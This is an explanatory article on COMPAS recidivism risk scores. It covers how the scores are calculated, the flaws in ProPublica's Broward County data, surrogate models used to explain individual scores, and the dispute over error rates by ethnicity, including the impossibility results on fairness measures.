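# Explaining individual COMPAS risk scores: age, prior offences and differences between ethnic groups

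## What COMPAS scores are and what the Broward County data contain

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that estimates how likely a person in the criminal justice system is to offend again. Courts, jails, prisons and probation services in the United States use it. It gives each person several scores, each from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). Northpointe, the company behind it, has been part of equivant since 2017 and has never published the full calculation, so a defendant who receives an 8 cannot work out how much age, past arrests and interview answers each contributed to it.

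In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants and released the data it had used, which linked the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, to their court records. Many researchers have since used those data to test whether the scores are fair to different groups. Others have trained models to imitate the scores and examined those models to see why a particular person gets a high-risk score. This second line of research relies constantly on the first.

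### Who uses COMPAS, and for what

Northpointe created COMPAS in 1998, mainly for planning rehabilitation. Northpointe (2011) described it as a risk and needs assessment. Risk is the chance of a new offence. Needs, which corrections departments call "criminogenic needs", are the circumstances behind a person's offending that a programme might change, such as drug use or lack of work. According to equivant's *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), the software suite around COMPAS has modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison, parole and community corrections. Broward County used the scores mainly in deciding whether to release or detain people awaiting trial. Judges elsewhere have seen the scores at sentencing, and in July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this provided that the scores came with warnings about the tool's limits.

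Ten years later, the best-documented users are state corrections departments. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists COMPAS among six high-risk systems in use. Prison and parole staff in the state conduct a 74-question interview, and the results guide which programmes people are referred to. A high score for substance abuse, for instance, triggers a referral to treatment. Staff can override the result. The corrections department names a different tool, which uses age, sex and criminal record, as its primary predictor of reoffending. But according to the same inventory entry, COMPAS also identifies high-risk people for closer parole supervision, so the two tools' roles partly overlap. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, although the state left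 it out of the previous year's inventory.

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) records 29,181 COMPAS assessments between July 2024 and June 2025, and spending of about $1.16 million on the software. The risk level affects how closely an agent supervises someone in the community, which programmes that person enters and how staff respond to a violation. It refers to risk over the next three years, whereas the Broward research uses a two-year period.

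There is less evidence about the tool's use in other places. A draft study by Severson (2026), *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, examined four years of the tool's performance at a New Mexico jail. Under the DC Department of Corrections' *Risk and Needs Assessment and Additional Screenings* (2025), case managers are to use a revised version, COMPAS-R, to identify inmates' needs. New York's parole board has also had access to COMPAS scores. Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* found that commissioners often refused release on safety grounds that contradicted the scores, but the study describes past decisions and does not establish use in 2026. ProPublica's work does not establish that Broward County still uses the tool either.

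The Broward scores date from 2013 and 2014 and come from the older design of COMPAS, so findings based on them may not apply to the revised version, COMPAS-R. In *Behind-the-Scenes*, equivant attributes the revision partly to customers' demand for a tool whose item weights are "clear and easy to explain". Wisconsin Department of Corrections instructions have prison staff use COMPAS-R to assign programmes.

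### How a score is built

Each pretrial defendant in Broward received at least three scores: a general score for the risk of any new offence, a violent score for the risk of a new violent offence, and a score for the risk of failing to appear in court. The research on explanations deals only with the general and violent scores.

The calculation begins with 137 questionnaire items. Defendants answer some of them and the rest come from criminal records, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (May 2016). *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) gives the fullest outside account of the next steps, based on the company's documentation. The software first condenses groups of items into subscales, each a single number for one theme, such as history of violence. It then multiplies each relevant subscale by a weight and adds the results to two weighted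 age terms. The total is the raw score, which can take any value, including a negative one.

For the violent score Northpointe has published the ingredients. In words:

*violent raw score = − (weight × current age) − (weight × age at first arrest) + (weight × history of violence) + (weight × vocational and educational problems) + (weight × history of noncompliance)*

Noncompliance includes being on probation or parole at the time of the current offence. The minus signs mean that a higher current age and a later first arrest both lower the score. A young person with a clean record can therefore score higher than a much older person with a short one. The documentation uses the same letter for every weight, though the weights may all differ, and gives no values. It may also be inaccurate. Rudin and colleagues found that the lowest raw scores at each age in Broward follow a bent line, steeper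 at younger ages, whereas the published formula implies a straight one. They could not confirm this against the software itself.

The general score has the same structure but draws on partly different subscales. Rudin and colleagues also counted how many of the items behind each subscale an outsider can recover from public records:

| Subscale | Score it feeds | Items in the questionnaire | Items recoverable from public records |
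|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 | 4 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 5 | 3 |
| History of violence | Violent | 9 | 8 |
| Vocational and educational | Both | 12 | 0 |
| Substance abuse | General | 10 | 0 |

Ethnicity is not an input, but some inputs may vary with it because schooling, employment and arrest histories differ on average between ethnic groups in the United States. One item asks how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage, and Rudin and colleagues regard such questions as direct proxies for socioeconomic status. Sex is also not an input to the violent recidivism formula. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it.

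The software then converts the raw score into a decile by comparing it with the scores of a local population. A decile of 7 places someone roughly in the seventh tenth of that population, counting up from the lowest risk. It does not mean a 70 per cent chance of reoffending, and the same raw score could become a 5 in one county and a 7 in another. COMPAS labels the deciles by risk: low for 1 to 4, medium for 5 to 7, and high for 8 to 10. Analysts of the Broward data often combine medium and high as "higher risk". ProPublica did so because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

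### The Broward County records

ProPublica chose Broward because it is a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, in a state with strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the county sheriff's office. They dropped assessments from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

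To learn people's criminal histories before and after they were scored, the reporters downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running to 1 April 2016, and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state to determine when each person was free to reoffend. The matching was wrong for a few per cent of people, and Barenstein later found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year files (*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019).

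Most later work starts from one of those two-year files. Downey, in *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case study, loads it as a table of 7,214 rows, one for each defendant, and 53 columns. The columns that matter most for explaining scores are these:

- age at the time of the assessment, also grouped as under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45;
- sex;
- recorded ethnicity, which is the sheriff's office's label (Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other) and not necessarily the person's own;
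- the number of prior offences;
- the degree of the current charge, felony or misdemeanour;
- the general score, as a decile and as a label;
- the violent score, in the same two forms;
- re-arrest within two years, yes or no, with a separate entry for violent offences.

The data use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. ProPublica counted new criminal charges that led to a jail booking, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. Such an arrest counts whether or not a conviction followed, and the data omit offences the police never learned of. Besides the two-year file, ProPublica released a database with fuller criminal histories and periods in jail and prison.

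The Broward County data don't include the questionnaire answers. The five subscales in the table above use 40 items, of which Rudin and colleagues could reconstruct 15, using extra probation records from the clerk's office. Everything about work, schooling and drug use is missing. An outsider can see each person's COMPAS scores and much of the criminal history used to calculate them, but not the rest of the inputs.

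### Models that imitate the scores

A model here is a rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction. Each fact it uses, such as age or the number of prior offences, is called a feature. Researchers seldom write the rule by hand. They usually give a computer many past cases with known answers and have it find a rule that fits them.

A surrogate model is trained to predict another system's outputs. A surrogate for COMPAS learns from the Broward table to predict the score or label that COMPAS gave each person, using only the public columns. If it succeeds, researchers can test it in ways they cannot test the real software, for example by changing someone's age from 22 to 42 and seeing how the prediction changes. But a surrogate can agree with COMPAS about most people and still calculate its predictions differently. The public columns don't include the interview answers, so if young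 defendants tend to give answers that raise the score, that increase will appear in the surrogate as an effect of age.

A decision tree is a common kind of model that consists of a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether the person is under 25, and the next, for those who are, whether they have more than two priors. Each route through the questions ends in a prediction and is easy to follow. A random forest combines many such trees, often hundreds. The computer builds each tree from a different random sample of the cases, considers only a few randomly chosen features at each question, and then averages the trees' predictions. Forests usually predict better than a single tree, but they contain too many trees for a person to follow.

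Researchers often use ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested than to a randomly chosen person who was not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For COMPAS itself, ProPublica reported a closely related measure, concordance, of 63.6 per cent with the three labels and 66.4 per cent with the ten deciles, compared with 68 per cent in a study by Northpointe. As a rule of thumb, Northpointe considers an AUC of 0.70 or more satisfactory. For a surrogate, the AUC instead compares people COMPAS labelled higher risk with people it labelled low risk, so a high value means close agreement with COMPAS but is not evidence that either predicts crime well.

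A per-person explanation divides a single prediction among the features. For example, a surrogate might give an invented defendant, a man of 23 with four priors and a misdemeanour charge, a 70 per cent chance of a higher-risk label, when the average for everyone in the data is 45 per cent. His age adds 16 points, his priors add 13 and the minor charge takes away 4, which together make up the 25-point difference. These numbers are called attributions, and they depend on the comparison with everyone in the data. If he were compared only with other men of 23, his age would contribute nothing, and his priors might account for most of any remaining difference.

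## Choosing what to explain and preparing the records

### Three different questions

A model could predict either of two columns in the Broward table: the score COMPAS gave, or whether police arrested the person again within two years. A model that predicts the score is a surrogate for COMPAS, while one that predicts re-arrest is a new risk tool built on the same people. Neither model explains what caused someone to be arrested again.

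Suppose a man of 30 has five priors. In a surrogate, the priors might add 25 percentage points to his chance of a higher-risk label, because COMPAS counts a criminal record against people. In a re-arrest model, they might add only 10 points, if people in Broward with five priors returned to jail only somewhat more often than others of the same age. The priors might still have no causal effect on whether he is arrested again. If police patrol his street heavily, the patrols may have led to the first five arrests and may well lead to a sixth, regardless of his record. But if he has lost one job after another because of his record and steals because he has no money, the record is part of the cause. The Broward data don't show which explanation is correct.

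For a defendant who wants to know why COMPAS gave an 8, only the surrogate is relevant, and researchers disagree about how much can be learned from it. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) describe their example as predicting the risk of violent recidivism, but their model predicts a high or low risk label. They warn that because they fitted it to COMPAS scores, they can conclude nothing about the commercial software. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) do try to draw conclusions about the software. They take a class of models that predict the score about equally well, and calculate the least and the most that such models can rely on ethnicity and sex. To turn that range into bounds on COMPAS itself, they make an assumption that nobody outside the company can check, namely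 that some model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them.

### Which score, in what form, and for whom

The general score has a larger sample and covers every kind of offence, but the violent score is easier to reconstruct. By Rudin and colleagues' count, outsiders can recover 11 of the 26 questionnaire items behind its subscales, against 4 of 26 for the general score. The violent score is also closer to the legal grounds for pretrial detention. In *It's COMPASlicated*, a critique of how computer scientists use such data, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note that courts accept few grounds besides flight and violent crime. ProPublica's violent-score sample has only 652 new violent arrests among 4,020 people, which makes it hard to train a model of violent re-arrest. A surrogate can still be trained on the violent score itself,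 since everyone in the sample has one.

The choice between raw scores and deciles also matters. The software produces raw scores before any comparison with a local population, so a formula fitted to them may resemble the original. Rudin and colleagues used raw scores for this reason. Deciles are closer to what officials use, but the step from 4 to 5 may cover a wider range of raw scores than the step from 8 to 9.

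A high/low label is the simplest target, and a model of it gives a probability that most readers can follow. But the label separates a score of 4 from a 5 while grouping a 5 with a 10, and someone has to choose the cut-off. In the two-year file, COMPAS labelled 3,897 people low, 1,914 medium and 1,403 high. Counting the medium group as higher risk, as ProPublica did, puts 3,317 people in the high category, while counting it as low leaves 1,403. Bao and colleagues list the arbitrary threshold among the dataset's faults and point out that psychologists' standards for testing such instruments call for looking at the full range of scores.

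Researchers then decide which ethnic groups to keep. ProPublica kept all six of the sheriff's categories in its regressions, but some were too small for precise estimates. The uncertainty (standard error) around its estimate for Native American defendants was about eleven times that for Black defendants. Researchers can avoid such estimates by dropping the small groups, but they usually drop Hispanic defendants too, who were numerous enough for ProPublica to detect a difference in their general scores. In the violent-score sample, 643 of the 4,020 people, or 16 per cent, were neither Black nor white.

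It is harder to decide whether to give the model recorded ethnicity as a feature. COMPAS doesn't use it, so a surrogate that leaves it out has inputs more like the real tool's. But a surrogate that includes it can reveal differences in scores that age and priors don't explain, and those differences may come from questionnaire answers that outsiders lack. Fisher and colleagues call ethnicity and sex "inadmissible" features to distinguish them from age, priors and the charge, but don't mean the term in a precise legal sense. The ethnicity column is also unreliable. Bao and colleagues cite research that found officers' records of ethnicity were inconsistent for every group except people recorded as Black, and criticise the Broward categories for treating Hispanic as a race.

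*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026) is the most recent study of individual explanations. It uses the violent score as a high/low label and keeps only Black and white defendants, to avoid sparse categories. The five features are ethnicity, age, prior offences, sex and whether the current charge is a felony.

### From 11,757 people to 3,373

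Samples of different sizes appear throughout the research, all cut from the same 11,757 pretrial defendants.

| People | Main use | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10,331 | Starting point for the two-year files | Defendants with a criminal case on record, less a block that ProPublica dropped |
| 7,214 | Error rates of the general score | People with a new arrest within two years, or with two years at liberty |
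| 6,172 | ProPublica's regression on the general score | Those whose charge or arrest lies within 30 days of the assessment |
| 4,743 | Public file for the violent score | People with a new violent arrest, or with no new arrest |
| 4,020 | ProPublica's regression on the violent score | The 4,743 after further filtering |
| 3,373 | Surrogates by Herbinger and colleagues and by Vuk and colleagues | Black and white defendants only |

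The block missing from the 10,331 consists of the last 756 identification numbers in the full list. Barenstein could find no reason for the omission. Many of the people with those numbers were assessed early enough to qualify for the two-year files.

Responsibly's *Demo*, a walkthrough for a software library on fairness, lists the filters that produce the group of 6,172. They remove people with no matching case, people charged only with ordinary traffic offences, people without two years of follow-up, and people whose charge falls outside the 30-day window. The group of 7,214 had already passed most of these tests and the traffic rule affects only two people, so the 30-day rule must account for nearly all of the 1,042 removed. The rule makes sense for a regression that uses the current charge, since a charge from another month may belong to a different case. ProPublica kept the larger group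 for calculating error rates, which requires only the score and the outcome.

The violent file has a more serious flaw. A person arrested again for, say, drug possession but not for violence should count as someone who did not reoffend violently. ProPublica's public file leaves such people out, as Barenstein notes, so they are also missing from the 4,020 and the 3,373. This is an odd way to choose a sample for a surrogate, because COMPAS calculated the scores before the later arrests. A model of the scores needs no follow-up period and could use almost everyone with a score and a criminal record. The filters remove people according to what happened to them afterwards, and those people probably have more priors than average, so a surrogate trained on the rest may misjudge how the score treats long records.

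### Errors in the records

Misspelt names and mistyped birth dates led ProPublica to match some scores to the wrong criminal records. It checked a random sample of 400 cases and found 15 wrong matches, an error rate of 3.75 per cent with a margin of 1.8 percentage points. If the same rate holds among the 3,373 people, between about 65 and 190 of them have the wrong record attached. These errors have little effect on averages, but they can invalidate an individual explanation, because it may attribute a person's score to somebody else's prior offences.

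The file also covers only charges in Broward County, according to Criminal Justice Datasheets, a project that documents datasets of this kind. A man with six convictions in Georgia and none in Broward would appear to have a clean record, and a new arrest in Miami would not count as recidivism.

Even the ages are slightly wrong, because ProPublica calculated them as of April 2016, when it collected the data, whereas COMPAS had scored people in 2013 and 2014. The discrepancy is more than three years for someone assessed in January 2013, although Barenstein puts it at up to two. A defendant listed as 23 may therefore have been 20 when COMPAS scored him, and at that age a few years make a large difference to the violent score.

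The best-known error concerns the two-year follow-up window. ProPublica's criminal records stop on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly left out these people if they had no new arrest, but wrongly kept them if they did, because its rule admitted anyone with either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years.

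Barenstein found 998 people who were in the file only because of this rule, all of whom had a new arrest. Removing them leaves 6,216 people and lowers the two-year re-arrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. An earlier cut-off, in January 2014, gives 36.3 per cent.

The mistake distorts any statistic that depends on how common re-arrest is. Among people labelled higher risk, the share with a new arrest (the positive predictive value) falls from 61 to 52 per cent after the correction. Among people labelled low risk, the share without a new arrest rises from 69 to 76 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS had labelled higher risk, stays at 32.3 per cent because all 998 extra people had new arrests and so were never counted in it. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had labelled low risk, barely changes because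 COMPAS had labelled almost the same share higher risk among the extra people (62 per cent) as among the others with new arrests (63 per cent).

For a model of re-arrest, the uncorrected file sets the starting point of every explanation about nine percentage points too high. A surrogate is affected less because the scores are correct, but its reference group, the people with whom an explanation compares the defendant, still contains too many who were arrested again. The violent file has the same problem.

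### What the public records leave out

Even if these errors were corrected, the records would still lack the interview answers to all 12 items on work and education. For the general score, they would also lack the answers to all 10 items on substance abuse.

Two hypothetical white men, both 28, each have two priors and a felony charge. The first has a steady job and a school diploma; the second has neither. COMPAS might give the first a violent score of 4 and the second a 7. A surrogate model with the usual five features must give both men the same prediction and the same feature-by-feature explanation. Its prediction would be wrong for at least one of them, and the public file doesn't show which. The lack of access to these inputs also matters to a defendant who wants to contest a score.

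A larger sample would not solve this, because a model that lacks some inputs uses the available ones as proxies for them. Rudin and colleagues make this objection to earlier attempts to explain COMPAS, including ProPublica's. Their estimate of the age effect, taken from the lowest raw scores at each age, is less affected by missing inputs, but it depends on assumptions about the software that only the company could confirm.

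### Arrest as a measure of offending

Unlike a surrogate, a model of re-arrest depends entirely on information about later crime, which police records measure badly. Many offences lead to no arrest, and some arrests involve no offence. If these errors affected everyone equally, they would mostly blur the results, but uneven errors can create a difference between groups where none exists. For example, 40 people in each of two ethnic groups of 100 could commit a new offence. If police arrest 30 of the offenders in one group and 20 in the other, the recorded re-arrest rates will be 30 and 20 per cent. A model trained on those data will rate the first group as riskier, and an accurate explanation of the model will attribute the difference to ethnicity or to some feature correlated with it.

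There is good reason to expect errors in arrest records to differ between ethnic groups. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that ethnic minorities in the United States are at higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police find by actively looking for them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that software used to direct police patrols may have the same weakness, so one tool's errors can enter another's data. It also objects to grouping different offences together, because someone unlikely to commit a violent crime while awaiting trial may be very likely to be arrested for drug possession.

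Arrests for violent offences look like a safer measure than drug arrests. The ethnic make-up of those arrested roughly matches what victims report about offenders, and some criminologists have regarded these arrests as the least biased evidence available. Fogliato and colleagues tested that view against national police data on reported crimes. According to Bao and colleagues, they found that the chance of arrest for a violent offence still varies with the details of the offence, including race. This weakens one argument for choosing violent re-arrest as a target, though the case against using drug arrests remains much stronger.

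Since nobody knows the true number of offences, another approach is to ask how biased the arrest records would have to be to change a conclusion. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) used a number to represent the amount of bias in the arrest data, then raised it from zero and noted where a finding about fairness reversed. They applied the method to COMPAS and to a risk tool built on Pennsylvania sentencing data. The method can't measure the actual bias, but it shows which conclusions a small amount of bias would overturn and which would hold even with a large amount.

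Prior offences come from the same police records, so the problem affects the features too. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson on her time as a public defender in New Orleans. She could infer almost nothing about a Black man from three past arrests, because police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, whereas the same record in a white man suggested serious trouble. A surrogate may correctly show that COMPAS raises both men's scores for their priors, but it can't show that the same number of priors reflects the same conduct.

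### Whether to use these data at all

Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using COMPAS data as a generic test for new methods. Their reasons go beyond the problems with arrest and recorded ethnicity. Re-arrest can be observed only among defendants whom a judge released or who could pay bail. The two-year window also runs past the end of many cases, so the outcome is no longer pretrial reoffending. And papers that use the data for a quick demonstration tend to copy their target and threshold from earlier papers, until those choices look standard. Bao and colleagues ask researchers who still use criminal justice data to work with people who know the courts, and recommend well-designed simulations to those who only need an example.

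Later work has largely accepted the criticism without abandoning the data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a study of trade-offs between fairness criteria, acknowledges the concerns and keeps its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with an earlier method. It also cautions that no reliable record of true reoffending exists. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris and colleagues, 2022) repeats the advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new approaches, but credits the data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness in the first place.

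The objections matter less for a surrogate than for a model of re-arrest, because biased arrest outcomes and unobserved behaviour in detention don't alter the score that COMPAS gave someone. The faults in the criminal histories, the recorded ethnicity and the selection of people remain. Vuk and colleagues use the data to illustrate a new method, a practice Bao and colleagues warned against, but their main evidence comes from mathematical proofs and simulations. The COMPAS example adds a demonstration on real people's records. It can't test whether the explanations match the reasons for those people's actual scores, because the data lack all 12 items on work and education and Vuk and colleagues had no access to the software.

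## Measuring error rates by ethnicity and the dispute over COMPAS

Explaining a difference between Black and white defendants requires first specifying which difference is meant and how large it is. In ProPublica's two-year file, COMPAS gave a higher-risk label (medium or high) to 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants. A surrogate can help explain that gap because the gap concerns scores alone. Most of the public dispute, though, has been about errors, meaning higher-risk labels for people whom police did not arrest again and low-risk labels for people whom they did. A surrogate trained on scores has no information about later arrests, so its attributions can't explain an error rate by themselves. The finding also depends on how error is measured, since Black defendants fare much worse by one common measure and white defendants fare slightly worse by another.

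### Counting the errors

COMPAS gives a level of risk and doesn't predict outright that someone will or will not be arrested, so counting errors requires a cut-off. ProPublica compared its low and higher-risk groups with what happened over the next two years, which gives what statisticians call a confusion table. These are the counts that ProPublica published for the two groups and that Downey reproduced from the public file:

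| Group and outcome | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Each measure in the dispute divides one of these counts by a different total. The false positive rate divides by the number of people with no new arrest, the false negative rate by the number with a new arrest, and the positive predictive value by the number with a higher-risk label.

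| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

These counts still include the people whom ProPublica wrongly kept in the file, so the re-arrest rates and predictive values are somewhat too high.

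The violent score, which the surrogate models by Herbinger, Vuk and their colleagues imitate, shows the same pattern. Its false positive rate was 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38 and 63 per cent respectively. Its positive predictive values were only 21 and 17 per cent, so about four in five people labelled higher-risk for violence had no new violent arrest within two years.

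### The charge and the reply

In May 2016, ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because its error rates differed by ethnicity. The tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants, and it more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. ProPublica added that criminal history could not explain the disparity, citing a regression in which ethnicity still predicted the label after adjusting for other factors.

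Northpointe answered in July with a report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company's summary of that report, ProPublica had relied on statistics that do not account for the two groups' different re-arrest rates. Northpointe proposed two other tests. "Accuracy equity" requires the scores to rank people equally well in each group, and "predictive parity" requires the positive predictive value to be the same in both groups. The company argued that COMPAS passed both tests and that its unequal error rates were what an unbiased scoring rule produces when one group has higher scores than the other.

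There is a good practical argument behind this. An official at a bail hearing has a score but doesn't know who will stay free of arrest, so cannot check how COMPAS rates those people. The official can use the chance that a higher-risk label will prove wrong. That chance was 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, a small difference in Black defendants' favour.

ProPublica stood by its findings and replied that the results look different from the defendant's point of view. COMPAS rated 59 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, but police later arrested only 51 per cent of all Black defendants. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 per cent. When COMPAS made a mistake, it was therefore more likely to rate a Black defendant too high and a white defendant too low.

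ProPublica made two slips in defending itself. It described 45 per cent as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified, but that share is 37 per cent. The 45 per cent refers to Black defendants with no new arrest. (Downey remarks that "false positive rate" could just as easily have meant either thing.)

The other slip concerns the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a higher-risk label is among people with a new arrest than among people without one. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. In a point-by-point answer to the company, ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own tables, 59 per cent of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of Black defendants. A higher-risk label raises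 the estimated chance of reoffending more for a white defendant, but from a lower starting point.

### Testing the scores by the standards of criminology

Some criminologists instead complained that ProPublica had ignored the accepted tests for bias. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), took their standard from educational and psychological testing. By that standard, a test is biased if the same score corresponds to different outcomes in different groups. One group can score higher on average without the test being biased, as long as its outcomes differ correspondingly.

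They kept the 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's regression sample. The general score ranked people about equally well in each group, with an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Re-arrest rates within each label were also fairly close, at 35 per cent for Black and 29 per cent for white defendants labelled low risk, 56 and 53 per cent for medium risk, and 75 and 73 per cent for high risk. They then tested whether adding ethnicity improved predictions of re-arrest based on the score, age and sex. At the same score, the odds of re-arrest were 1.09 times as high for Black defendants, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The odds also did not rise more steeply with the score in one group than in the other.

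The evidence is weaker for the violent score. The odds of re-arrest were 1.24 times as high for Black defendants, which again was not statistically significant, but violent arrests are few and the statistical test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Among people with a high violent score, police re-arrested 47 per cent of Black defendants and 38 per cent of white defendants for violence. If that difference is real, Black defendants have a higher risk of re-arrest than white defendants with the same violent score, which would be a flaw in COMPAS but not the one ProPublica alleged.

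Flores and colleagues also objected that the two recidivism scales were built for people under supervision after conviction, whereas ProPublica studied people awaiting trial. This is a sound warning about how far the results generalise. But Broward County used the scores before trial, so the objection applies to its practice at least as much as to ProPublica's analysis.

Their objection to ProPublica's cut-off did little to support their case. Counting medium and high scores together, they calculated false positive rates of 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants. When they counted only high scores, the rates fell to 14 and 5 per cent, so the ratio between the groups rose from about two to about three. ProPublica had already reported a similar result. However, the stricter cut-off does weaken ProPublica's argument about people rated too high, because it flagged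 only 27 per cent of Black defendants and 11 per cent of white defendants, far below the re-arrest rate in either group.

Flores and colleagues showed that a general score meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants. This weakens ProPublica's conclusion that the score performed differently for the two groups, which rested partly on a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap in false positives remains, and it also appears in Flores and colleagues' own tables.

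### Why the measures conflict

Several groups of researchers soon worked out, independently, that the two sides' figures were not in conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the simplest account, an identity that holds for any group at any cut-off. With *p* for the re-arrest rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value:

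*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

This is only a way of counting. COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to a share 1 − FNR of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest, which comes to 1,369 people. For each of them there were (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the same label and no new arrest, or 0.588, which makes 805. To get the false positive rate, one divides by the number with no new arrest, and the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) makes that change of denominator. The actual figures check out:

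- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

If COMPAS had a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37 for both groups, close to its overall figures, only the re-arrest rates, 0.514 and 0.394, would still differ. The identity would then give false positive rates of 42.6 and 26.2 per cent, a gap of about 16 points, compared with the actual gap of 21. Adjusting the cut-offs could not close this gap while keeping PPV and FNR equal across the groups.

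The false positive rates could be equal if the false negative rates differed. Chouldechova calculated that if PPV stayed at the white defendants' level for both groups, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one would raise the Black false negative rate, the share of later-arrested Black defendants whom COMPAS rated as low risk, to about 70 per cent.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, also considered the low-risk label. If each label has the same re-arrest rate in both groups, the group with the higher overall re-arrest rate must have a larger share of its members labelled higher risk, including a larger share of those who are not re-arrested. The Broward labels don't quite meet this condition, because police re-arrested 35 per cent of low-risk Black defendants and 29 per cent of low-risk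 white defendants. Meeting it exactly would widen the gap in false positive rates. If 61 per cent of higher-risk people and 31 per cent of low-risk people were re-arrested in both groups, and the overall re-arrest rates stayed the same, the false positive rates would be about 55 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that needs no cut-off. It concerns scores that are probabilities, and three conditions one might want them to meet:

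- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a probability of 0.6, 60 per cent have a new arrest, and likewise for every other value.
- Balance for the negative class: people with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

A set of scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal re-arrest rates or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its re-arrest rate, *p*. If *y* is the average score of group members with a new arrest and *x* is the average score of those without one, then *p = p·y + (1 − p)·x*, which rearranges to *x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)*. The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups, so *p*/(1 − *p*) would also have to be the same, but it is 1.06 for Black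 defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, because the rearranged equation would then divide by zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the groups' re-arrest rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to a judge's own estimates as much as to software. COMPAS deciles are not probabilities, so strictly the theorem applies to the re-arrest probabilities that someone might assign to each decile. In these terms, ProPublica had shown that COMPAS fails both balance conditions, and ProPublica's critics had shown that COMPAS is roughly calibrated.

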